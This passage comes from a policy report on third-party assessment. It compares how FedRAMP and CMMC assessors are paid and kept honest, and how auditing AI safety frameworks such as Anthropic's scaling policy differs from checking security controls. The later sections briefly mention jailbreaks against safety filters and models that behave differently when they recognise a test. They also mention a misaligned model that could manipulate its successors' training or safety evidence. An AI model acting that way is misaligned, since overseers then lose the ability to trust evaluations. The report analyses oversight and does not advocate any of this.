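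McLaughlin and Rishikof concede that the Pentagon could probably delay Phase 2, because the rules already provide for gradual implementation. Removing requirements from existing contracts goes further than a delay. Davies's memo also barred waivers during the review, although the regulation lets senior acquisition officials decide on them case by case. McLaughlin and Rishikof consider the bar on waivers the clearest legal defect.

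They also argue that the Pentagon did not properly explain its change of policy. It had created CMMC because contractors' reports about their own security were unreliable, but then went back to relying on them without saying why they would now be accurate. The two memos did not discuss Chinese or Russian spying, or the money that assessors and contractors had invested because of the published deadline.

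These are critics' arguments, not a court's findings. The critics acknowledge that if the Pentagon followed its review with a proper rulemaking, much of the procedural objection would disappear from then on. A successful lawsuit might help only the companies that brought it.

Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed any loosening of the standard in Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*.

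Davies answered that a company can pass an assessment without being secure. A certificate describes a network on one date, and she wanted checks that keep up with attackers. She also complained that CMMC ignores the systems that run factory machinery, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. Both criticisms are fair, but a self-assessment every three years has the same faults and no independent assessor. The Cyber AB agreed that CMMC should cover factory systems and reward continuous monitoring, so the Pentagon could make both changes and still keep outside assessment.

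### What the review found

Davies gave a new CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days to review the programme. The Pentagon also asked companies which security requirements reduce risk, which mostly create paperwork, and how it could give credit for commercial security products.

It received over 1,100 responses, totalling more than 10,000 pages. Davies told a conference in September that more than half the respondents supported the pause and some kind of reform. According to Harper, she also said assessors had asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors were following the rules, and acknowledged that it still had to solve that problem.

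Internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defense companies, give a better idea of respondents' objections than their support for a pause does. Federal News Network reported on the summaries in October, and Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* relayed its findings. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned the cost of third-party assessments, which was one expense among several.

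The responses therefore fit the cost estimates, with much of the burden coming from requirements that the suspension left in place. Respondents chose to take part, so their answers may not represent the whole industry. One respondent, the university technology association EDUCAUSE, wanted more flexible requirements and more help from Pentagon experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

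Unclear labelling of CUI was a common complaint. Davies's office said companies and defense leaders had identified the way the government labels CUI as a main difficulty. If a Pentagon office labels too many documents as CUI, its contractors must protect more computers and pay to have more of them assessed. The Pentagon could reduce that cost by training its staff, without changing CMMC's security requirements.

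Many companies continued their CMMC work despite the pause. In a survey by Redspin, a cybersecurity firm, most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it, and security spending had changed little, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. The companies may have expected the requirement to return.

By late October, the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The options Hive Systems describes include giving assessors more consistent guidance, marking CUI better and explaining more clearly which systems need protection. Changes that would take longer include giving credit for work done under other security standards, setting new deadlines for fixing gaps, and moving to the third revision of NIST SP 800-171. GAO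 had noted that updating the training and exams for a new revision could take up to a year.

The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form, which would fit the available workforce better than the original plan. At June's pace, C3PAOs could certify about 10,000 companies over three years, so the Pentagon could begin with the contractors whose information would do the most damage if stolen. At the end of October, the task force's ideas were still options, and Phase 2 had no new date. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

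## Can an assessor paid by the company it assesses be trusted?

In both FedRAMP and CMMC, the company under review chooses and pays its assessor, though both programmes have rules to keep the assessor honest. Letting contractors assess themselves has worked badly, so an outside assessor is probably still an improvement, even when the company pays. But a large experiment in India suggests that assessors report far more accurately when someone other than the company picks them, pays them and checks their work.

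### The incentive to please the client

An assessor that fails a client may not get hired again, and other companies may hear that it is strict. It can avoid this without lying, by accepting weak evidence, wording a finding gently or no longer asking for a document the client doesn't want to produce.

Suppose a C3PAO does 30 assessments a year, roughly the average at June 2026's pace, and earns $31,000 from each. It might lose one future fee by failing a client, but it might lose a year's income of $930,000 if it wrongly passed the client and lost its authorization as a result. A firm that cared only about money would gain from leniency whenever the chance of losing its authorization was below about 3%.

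The example is crude. Many assessors care about doing the job properly, and a firm that lost its authorization might lose much more than a year's income. But a severe penalty will not deter a firm that does not expect to be caught.

The General Services Administration told ProPublica that the system "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. The safeguards have to ensure that auditors meet those expectations.

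### Advising and assessing the same client

An assessor that helped design a client's security would be checking its own work. FedRAMP therefore bars a firm from assessing a cloud service within two years of advising on it, though it may make exceptions for pilots. CMMC's code of conduct in the eCFR bars anyone who helped a company prepare for a CMMC assessment from assessing that company for three years.

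FedRAMP bars a firm from assessing a service it has advised on, but not from advising the same provider on a different product. The firm might then assess the provider leniently to protect its advisory income.

CMMC's certified professionals can also do both consulting and assessment work, as long as they follow the conflict rules. According to the eCFR, C3PAOs must keep a record of their consulting clients for six years, so investigators can check whether a C3PAO has assessed a company it also advised.

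FedRAMP's 2026 rules let an assessor suggest better security techniques or clearer reporting during an assessment, unless this would probably compromise its objectivity. The assessor may not tell a provider that it will pass if it builds something a certain way. Allowing some advice is sensible, because an assessor who notices a dangerous setting should say so. But the limit is hard to enforce, since FedRAMP will rarely hear the conversation.

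Assessors can also have an interest in the tools they use. MeriTalk reported that an A2LA policy requires FedRAMP assessors that use their own tools to explain in writing how they will stay impartial. A2LA and FedRAMP then review the explanation.

CMMC's code of conduct requires everyone in the program to report assessment results accurately and to disclose conflicts of interest in writing. They must report a conviction for fraud or a similar offense within 30 days. People or firms that break the code can lose their credential or accreditation, according to the Infosec Institute, a training company.

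### Second reviewers and penalties

The quality reviewer on a CMMC assessment works for the same C3PAO as the assessment team, and the firm wants to keep the client. This makes the reviewer better at catching careless mistakes than at resisting commercial pressure.

The provider does not pay FedRAMP's own reviewers, but it assembles the package they read, including the assessor's findings. FedRAMP also expects the assessor to take part in its review and explain any concerns, but the provider takes part too. An assessor reluctant to criticize its client in writing may be no more willing to do so with the client present.

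Both programmes can end an assessor's status, though ProPublica reported only a corrective action plan in the Kratos case.

The False Claims Act adds a financial risk for companies that lie to the government by letting it recover money from anyone who knowingly submits false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. In 2021 the Justice Department began using the law against contractors that knowingly misrepresented their cybersecurity. *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, counted nine settlements by April 2025, the largest two for $11 million each.

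This affects assessors mostly through their clients. A contractor that fears a lawsuit has a reason to want an accurate assessment, but one that doesn't expect to be sued may prefer a lenient one.

### The dispute over the accreditation body's board

In spring 2021, critics objected that some directors of the CMMC accreditation body, now called the Cyber AB, owned consulting firms. The body approved the firms that would assess contractors, and these directors could sell advice to the same contractors.

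Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* described Regan Edens, a director of the accreditation body who had founded a consulting firm in 2019. In an interview published by PreVeil, an encryption company he called a partner of his firm, he recommended PreVeil's product. The published interview originally mentioned his role at the accreditation body.

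Leslie Weinstein, a CMMC consultant, argued that contractors would want to hire a director for inside information. They might also hope for help in a dispute with their assessor, because the director's organization controlled the assessor's future. Weinstein had recently joined HITRUST, one of the organizations she thought the Pentagon should have used instead, so she had an interest too.

Edens said mentioning his role was an honest mistake and that the body's policy did not forbid it. The board's chairman, Karlton Johnson, said promotional activity that February had fallen short of the body's ethical standards. Johnson, who ran a consulting firm himself, also said the Pentagon had chosen to recruit directors from industry. His predecessor had resigned during a separate dispute over a funding proposal that critics saw as "pay-to-play".

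According to Weinstein, directors were already barred from becoming C3PAOs for two years but could still consult. Inside Cybersecurity reported that the Pentagon's contract also required the body to submit a plan for handling conflicts of interest.

The current regulation is stricter. Directors must disclose any actual, potential or perceived conflict to the Pentagon in writing, and they must stay out of CMMC work for a year after leaving the board. The conflict policy must also require people in the programme to avoid anything that could create the appearance of a conflict.

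But the regulation restricts current directors less clearly than former ones. It does not expressly ban current directors from selling CMMC advice, although the duty to avoid apparent conflicts could cover this, depending on how the Cyber AB and the Pentagon interpret that duty.

### How well contractors assess themselves

The alternative to a paid assessor is often self-assessment, which the Cyber AB says has failed. Other evidence points the same way.

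The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) examined ten contractors that had agreed to follow NIST SP 800-171. The auditors found that:

- eight did not properly lock accounts after failed logins or long periods of inactivity
- seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
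- seven did not enforce strong passwords
- six did not fix known vulnerabilities promptly
- six did not protect CUI on removable devices such as USB drives

Some contractors had decided a requirement did not suit them. One said multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses, and another thought it was unnecessary because its building was secure. An outside assessor might have accepted these excuses too, but would at least have had to compare them with the written requirement.

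The Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for checking whether contractors complied, and they did not always know which contractors held controlled unclassified information (CUI). The sample was small and not statistically representative, so it can't show how common these faults were among all contractors.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104 on a scale from -203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was -142. The reported score would have met the 88-point minimum for a conditional CMMC certificate, which the consultant's score missed by 230 points.

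MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's warning and three months after a government subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company admitted these facts when it settled in March 2025. The whistleblower, who received $851,000, was the company's head of security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

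The Pentagon did not learn of the consultant's finding because the company kept its old score on file. An outside check protects the government much less if the company can ignore an unwelcome result. CMMC closes this gap by requiring the C3PAO to file its assessment report in a government database.

More recent survey evidence is mixed. In May 2026, Merrill Research surveyed 302 defense contractors for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services to such contractors. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the average self-assessed score had risen from 33 to 51 in a year, but the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate had fallen from 89% to 65%.

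Confidence may have dropped because contractors looked more closely at their scores, expecting outside assessments in November. If so, the drop is a good sign, though it also means that many had been too confident before. The Pentagon's suspension can't explain the drop, because the survey took place two months earlier.

Kiteworks, another security company, released a survey the same week in August. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described the two surveys as consistent. Both companies sell to defense contractors and may benefit if readers conclude that contractors need help. Neither survey tested contractors' networks.

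### What Microsoft's assessors told FedRAMP

Outside assessment can also fail to give the government an accurate picture. According to ProPublica's 2026 investigation, FedRAMP knew that assessors might hold back criticism of the companies paying them, so it encouraged assessors to share confidentially any negative feedback they would not raise with their clients or put in official reports.

The former reviewer says FedRAMP learned this way in 2020 that Coalfire and Kratos had doubts about GCC High. If so, agencies that relied on Kratos's official recommendation did not know about those doubts. Kratos denies that its discussions with FedRAMP were a back channel. Microsoft says it was unaware of any back channel and always responded to requests. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

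People who had worked with FedRAMP told ProPublica that the confidential reports revealed problems the government might otherwise have missed. They acknowledged, though, that such reports undermined the purpose of hiring an independent assessor. The General Services Administration says assessors should record problems as formal findings so that the provider can fix them.

FedRAMP's 2024 team finished reviewing only two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found fundamental problems with how Microsoft looked for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. This does not prove the assessors were wrong in 2020, because the service could have changed in four years. FedRAMP approved GCC High with continued oversight and a cover report that warned agencies about unknown risks. Microsoft says it has met the conditions.

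A government buyer, like an assessor paid by the company, can have a reason to want a favorable result. The Justice Department had approved GCC High in early 2020 and was using it across the department. Its chief information officer later urged FedRAMP to finish the review. If FedRAMP had rejected the service, the department would have had to defend its own decision or replace a system it depended on.

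In ProPublica's earlier reporting on Microsoft's use of foreign engineers, a former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos on several FedRAMP assessments said Microsoft's role was like "leading the witness". This is one person's description, but it points to another weakness. An assessor often depends on the client to explain a complicated system, and the client can steer the assessor toward the parts that work well.

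### When a company deceives its assessor

In December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted a former senior manager at a government contractor over the security of a cloud platform used by the Army and other agencies. ProPublica identified the contractor as Accenture.

According to the Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), the manager falsely claimed that the platform met FedRAMP's High baseline and the Pentagon's requirements for impact levels 4 and 5. Others had repeatedly warned that it lacked necessary access controls, logging and monitoring. Prosecutors allege that she hid these faults from outside assessors in 2020 and 2021 and told colleagues to conceal the platform's true state during tests and demonstrations.

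She faces charges of wire fraud, major government fraud and obstructing federal audits, and has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government.

If the allegations are true, a different payment system would not have solved the problem, because a staged demonstration can also fool an assessor with no financial tie to the company. Direct access to the system and confidential interviews with staff who know about the faults would help.

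### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change an assessor's incentives comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required certain heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year.

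Gujarat already had safeguards similar to those in FedRAMP and CMMC. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. The regulator could disqualify them for inaccurate reports. Gujarat also barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, a limit missing from the US programmes' main assessor rules.

These safeguards did not work well. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

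The experiment covered 473 factories. About half stayed in the existing system, and the researchers randomly chose the rest for a new one with four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- **Pooled payment.** A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the pollution readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the checks but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
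- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives, not from more honest firms joining the new system.

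Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at factories in the new system. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate readings.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say exactly how much each one helped. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy made a difference by itself. They also argued that the changes support one another. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, an audit firm could benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the back-checks.

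Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Cybersecurity is harder to back-check than pollution because two competent assessors can disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, as the Pentagon's own assessors and its inspector general did over inactive accounts. There is also no similar evidence that FedRAMP or CMMC assessors charge less than a proper assessment costs. But the Gujarat auditors faced the same basic conflict of interest, and neither qualifications nor the threat of disqualification kept them honest.

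### Which of these fixes FedRAMP and CMMC use

Neither programme has adopted any of the four changes in full:

| Change tested in Gujarat | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2, with outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No; the provider chooses | No; the contractor chooses |
| Pooled payment at a fixed fee | No; the provider pays | No; the contractor pays |
| Random back-checks | No; FedRAMP reviews each package but does not routinely repeat the tests | No; DIBCAC can reassess a contractor if something casts doubt on its certificate |
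| Pay for accuracy | No; poor work can cost a firm its recognition | No; misconduct can cost a firm its authorization |

FedRAMP can avoid the conflict by assessing a service itself, but it reserves this for a few priority services.

CMMC's power to reassess contractors is the closest either programme comes to a back-check. Reassessment depends on a tip or other warning sign, so a C3PAO that wrongly passes a contractor may never have its work rechecked if nobody complains. Random checks would create some risk of discovery in every case.

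Random checks would be affordable on a small scale. At June 2026's pace of 279 certificates a month, rechecking 5% would mean about 14 extra assessments a month. If each cost $31,000, they would cost about $5.2 million a year in total, or $1,550 per certified company. A C3PAO doing 30 assessments a year could expect one or two of them to be rechecked. In the earlier example, leniency stopped being profitable once the chance of losing authorization reached about 3%. Rechecking 5% of assessments could raise the chance above that level, but only if the second team usually spotted a false pass and the Cyber AB was willing to remove the firm responsible.

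## How does reviewing an AI safety framework differ from checking security controls?

Rechecking assessors' work deters leniency only if a second competent team would usually reach the same answer. It usually would for a security control, but for an AI safety framework that depends on what the team is checking. Two teams should agree on whether a company published a report on time, but they could reasonably disagree about how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

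### Checking one security control

Multifactor authentication is one of the 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2. In the Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide*, it has four objectives:

- the company has identified its privileged accounts, such as those of system administrators
- administrators use multifactor authentication when they log in directly at a machine
- administrators use it when they log in over a network
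- ordinary users use it when they log in over a network

At the manufacturer with the Navy drawings, an assessor might read the list of accounts and the login settings, ask the administrator how logins work, and watch people log in. Suppose the company requires a second factor for every network login, but an administrator standing at the server needs only a password. The company would fail the second objective and therefore the whole requirement.

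Assessors still use some judgement. Under the guide, they choose what to examine, whom to interview and what to test, and they decide when they have enough evidence. But they do not have to decide whether multifactor authentication is worth having or which logins need it, because NIST has already settled both questions.

### Judging one AI commitment

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its safety framework in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect on July 8, 2026 sets a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The threshold covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

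For models that cross this threshold, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve protections including classifiers, which are automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, and controls on which trusted users can be exempt from them. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the filters.

An assessor would first have to judge whether the threshold is in the right place. Anthropic's policy gives no number for "significantly", and OpenAI sets its threshold differently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by ailabwatch, quotes OpenAI's threshold for models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That comparison gives testers a baseline that Anthropic's wording lacks, but Anthropic's also covers using the weapon. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold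 and not the other's.

Thresholds can also change. Anthropic (2026) says it revised its second threshold, for *novel* weapons, in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold used to cover AI that could significantly help threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report said its models may give relevant threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold. An assessor who checked only the current wording would not ask whether the change was justified. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, the blogger thezvi called substitution a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that path.

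The assessor would then have to judge whether the company's tests would detect the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a test on pathogens, which might measure the ability to create a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. A test can also be too easy to give a useful warning, or so hard that a dangerous model fails it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer show improvement because its models already score near the top.

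These tests are harder to interpret than a login check because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts, an assessor who makes 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, and would need about 300 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. More attempts would not help if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, as models sometimes can.

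Next, the assessor would have to judge whether the protections are enough. This partly depends on how well the filters resist jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. An attacker may find a jailbreak that the assessor's team did not think of, so a failed attack by the team is only limited evidence that the filters are strong.

But it also depends on whether the filters are switched on. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the usual reviews would not have caught misuse.

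Anthropic later used one of its models to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from its own teams or deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

An assessor could have found this gap without knowing any biology, by listing every route to the model and checking that the filters ran on each one. Making the list would have been harder. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, so an assessor who accepted the company's own scope could have missed them too. CMMC assessors face the same problem when a defense contractor leaves a computer out of scope.

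Finally, the assessor would check whether Anthropic followed its own process. The policy requires a risk report every three to six months, covering the company's models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, exactly 30 days earlier. The chief executive and a designated safety officer must approve each report, and at least 200 employees must receive an unredacted copy. An assessor can verify all of this from records and interviews.

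### Four different reviews

These questions belong to four different reviews, and a buyer told that a framework has been "independently reviewed" needs to know which of them the assessor did.

| Review | What the assessor asks | Example | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the framework cover everything it must? | It sets a threshold for biological weapons | Inspection |
| Compliance | Did the company follow it? | The filters ran on all the traffic they were meant to cover | Mostly inspection |
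| Test soundness | Would the tests detect a dangerous ability? | The test measures weapon-making skill, not textbook knowledge | Mostly expert judgement |
| Acceptable risk | Is the remaining risk low enough? | The safeguards justify releasing the model | Expert judgement |

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) similarly distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are enough to control the risk. Anthropic has committed to hiring a third party about once a year to check that it followed the main procedures in its policy. Under that policy, the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

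An accredited firm could in principle do all four reviews, but accreditation would give a buyer less assurance about the last two, because there is little agreement on what a good answer looks like.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how these reviews can give different results. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that:

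- Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no"
- the survey of how staff used the model was too small and its questions were too coarse
- the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it

METR judged that the evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests suggested that the model could not do the work. An inspector could have found the miscounted response, but recognizing the other two faults required knowledge of surveys and AI research.

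A CMMC assessor must mark a requirement as not met unless the evidence shows that the company meets it. Under that rule, Anthropic's report would have failed even though METR believed its main claim. A pass or fail alone would have hidden either the weak evidence or METR's agreement with the claim, so the buyer would need to read METR's reasoning.

It is also less clear who can decide what risk is acceptable. An agency official can accept risk for the agency's own systems, but if an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would have no connection to the agency that bought the model or the company that built it. An assessor can estimate that risk, but neither its expertise nor its contract gives it the authority to accept the risk for the public.

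### What the law requires a framework to contain

Recent laws give assessors a basis for checking completeness and compliance. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act built on voluntary frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer:

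- sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests for them
- chooses safeguards and decides whether they are adequate
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- protects model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft
- responds to serious safety incidents
- manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 with agreed amendments, takes a similar approach.

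The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires more detail about how developers decide that a risk is acceptable. They must define measurable levels of risk, justify their criteria for accepting the remaining risk, and regularly assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it.

All three leave developers considerable freedom to choose their own thresholds, so a complete framework can still be a weak one.

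A developer may also have more than one framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The policy leaves legal definitions, such as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, to compliance documents. An agency would need to specify which document the assessor should check, since a favorable finding on one would not apply to the other.

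### The missing baseline

AI developers have no equivalent of NIST SP 800-171. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one organization's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's policy has also become less like a checklist. GovAI explains that the first version, from 2023, paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not implement them in time. The third version, from February 2026, instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

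This change makes sense because a fixed list could require useless safeguards and omit ones that a new kind of model needs. But an assessor can check a list more consistently than an argument.

Developers themselves have found it hard to apply thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert opinion, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a more serious level in its framework than the "high" level it had assigned to earlier models.

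A standard could still make reviews more consistent without setting every threshold. For example, CMMC lets each contractor set its own time limit for inactive accounts but requires the contractor to follow it. An AI standard could require a developer to state how many attempts it makes on each test and what result would trigger more safeguards. Assessors could then check that the developer had set clear rules in advance, though they would need expertise to judge whether the rules were sensible.

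### Models that change faster than reviews

A yearly assessment like FedRAMP's may be too slow for AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its use could make some findings misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding include the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change.

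For example, an assessor might find that a model's filters block a set of known jailbreaks. That finding should expire if the company replaces the filters or gives the model new tools, such as the ability to order laboratory supplies. A finding about who approves releases could last longer.

The framework can change during the review period. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, after nine months without changes. Many of the changes were minor, but a compliance review covering the year to August 2026 would have to establish which of six versions applied to each decision.

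Some of the most capable models may never go on sale. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its top Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not gone through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release.

A FedRAMP assessor examines the service that an agency will use, so the assessor would have no reason to examine Model 2. But an internal model can affect the products an agency buys. AI already writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems. Anthropic also warns in its policy that a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful goals its developers did not intend, could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. An internal model could also cause harm without reaching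 a customer, for example if someone stole it.

Anthropic's policy requires a risk report to cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose certain risks significantly greater than those it has already reported. At a minimum, this includes models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An assessor who saw only the reported models could not check Anthropic's decision to leave out the others, so the assessor would need a full list of internal models and what each one does.

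### What an assessor would need to see

A CMMC assessor can check multifactor authentication with a list of accounts, some settings and a few demonstrations. Brundage and colleagues propose giving AI auditors access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to what the audit covers and how much confidence it should provide. They also want auditors to see how a company divides its computing power, which could show whether the company uses as much of it for safety work as it claims.

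To repeat a developer's test, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders who follow a developer's written procedure sometimes find errors in the original test, or find that a small change in wording greatly changes the result. Repeating every test would be expensive, so assessors usually concentrate on surprising results and those close to a threshold.

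Developers have legitimate reasons to limit this access. Details of a successful biological weapons test could help an attacker, and a stolen model could be worth far more than the assessor's fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Some reviewers already receive confidential material. Anthropic gave METR non-public documents for its February review, as METR explains in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Under Anthropic's current policy, reviewers conducting a full external review receive the risk report with only legally necessary redactions and may publish their criticisms if they keep confidential details secret. But the policy requires such a review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research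 and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request one, but it had not done so for the August report.

That report shows why access matters. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review the draft. According to The Next Web, the model described the report as largely faithful but objected that one section was more reassuring than the internal evidence justified. It also wrote that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' behavior. This was a first-party check, since Anthropic's own product reviewed its work, and it took only 24 minutes. But the model could raise these objections only because it had seen material the public had not.

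### What assessors could audit today

The strongest reply to these difficulties is that auditors already know how to check many of a framework's promises, because those promises concern the company's organization. They can establish whether the right people approved a release, whether employees can report concerns anonymously and whether the company published what it said it would. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors and penetration testers under controlled terms.

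These checks can find real problems. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. A competent auditor could have found the delay in the company's records. The missing techniques mattered more because they might have made a model seem less capable than it was, and only someone who understood AI testing would have noticed the omission. The contractor platforms were a more serious failure, which an auditor with access to the right systems could have found without settling any scientific dispute.

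However, auditing only what is easy to check would give companies a reason to make fewer firm promises. After its 2024 review, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. It said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, which is a reasonable explanation. But the change also made the commitment easier to meet, and an assessor who checked only compliance would have recorded an improvement.

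## Who reviews AI developers now, and what accredited schemes have been proposed?

AI developers in the United States largely choose who reviews their safety work. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluates some of their models under voluntary agreements. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, work under terms they negotiate with each developer. Neither organization is accredited. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the negotiated terms, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluations.

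### CAISI's voluntary agreements

CAISI can't require a developer to hand over a model, so it depends on agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after a model's release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

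Developers often give CAISI a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, so testers can measure what it can do without them. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A private assessor would struggle to match this for weapons risks, where even the correct answer to a test question may be secret.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's new name, lists duties that include evaluating cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks, but not checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The office must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That duty may make its officials reluctant to publish unfavorable findings about American products.

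CAISI also has a small budget and unstable leadership. Burke (2026) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ProPublica gave the same $10 million figure for FedRAMP. The administration hired and fired a CAISI director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

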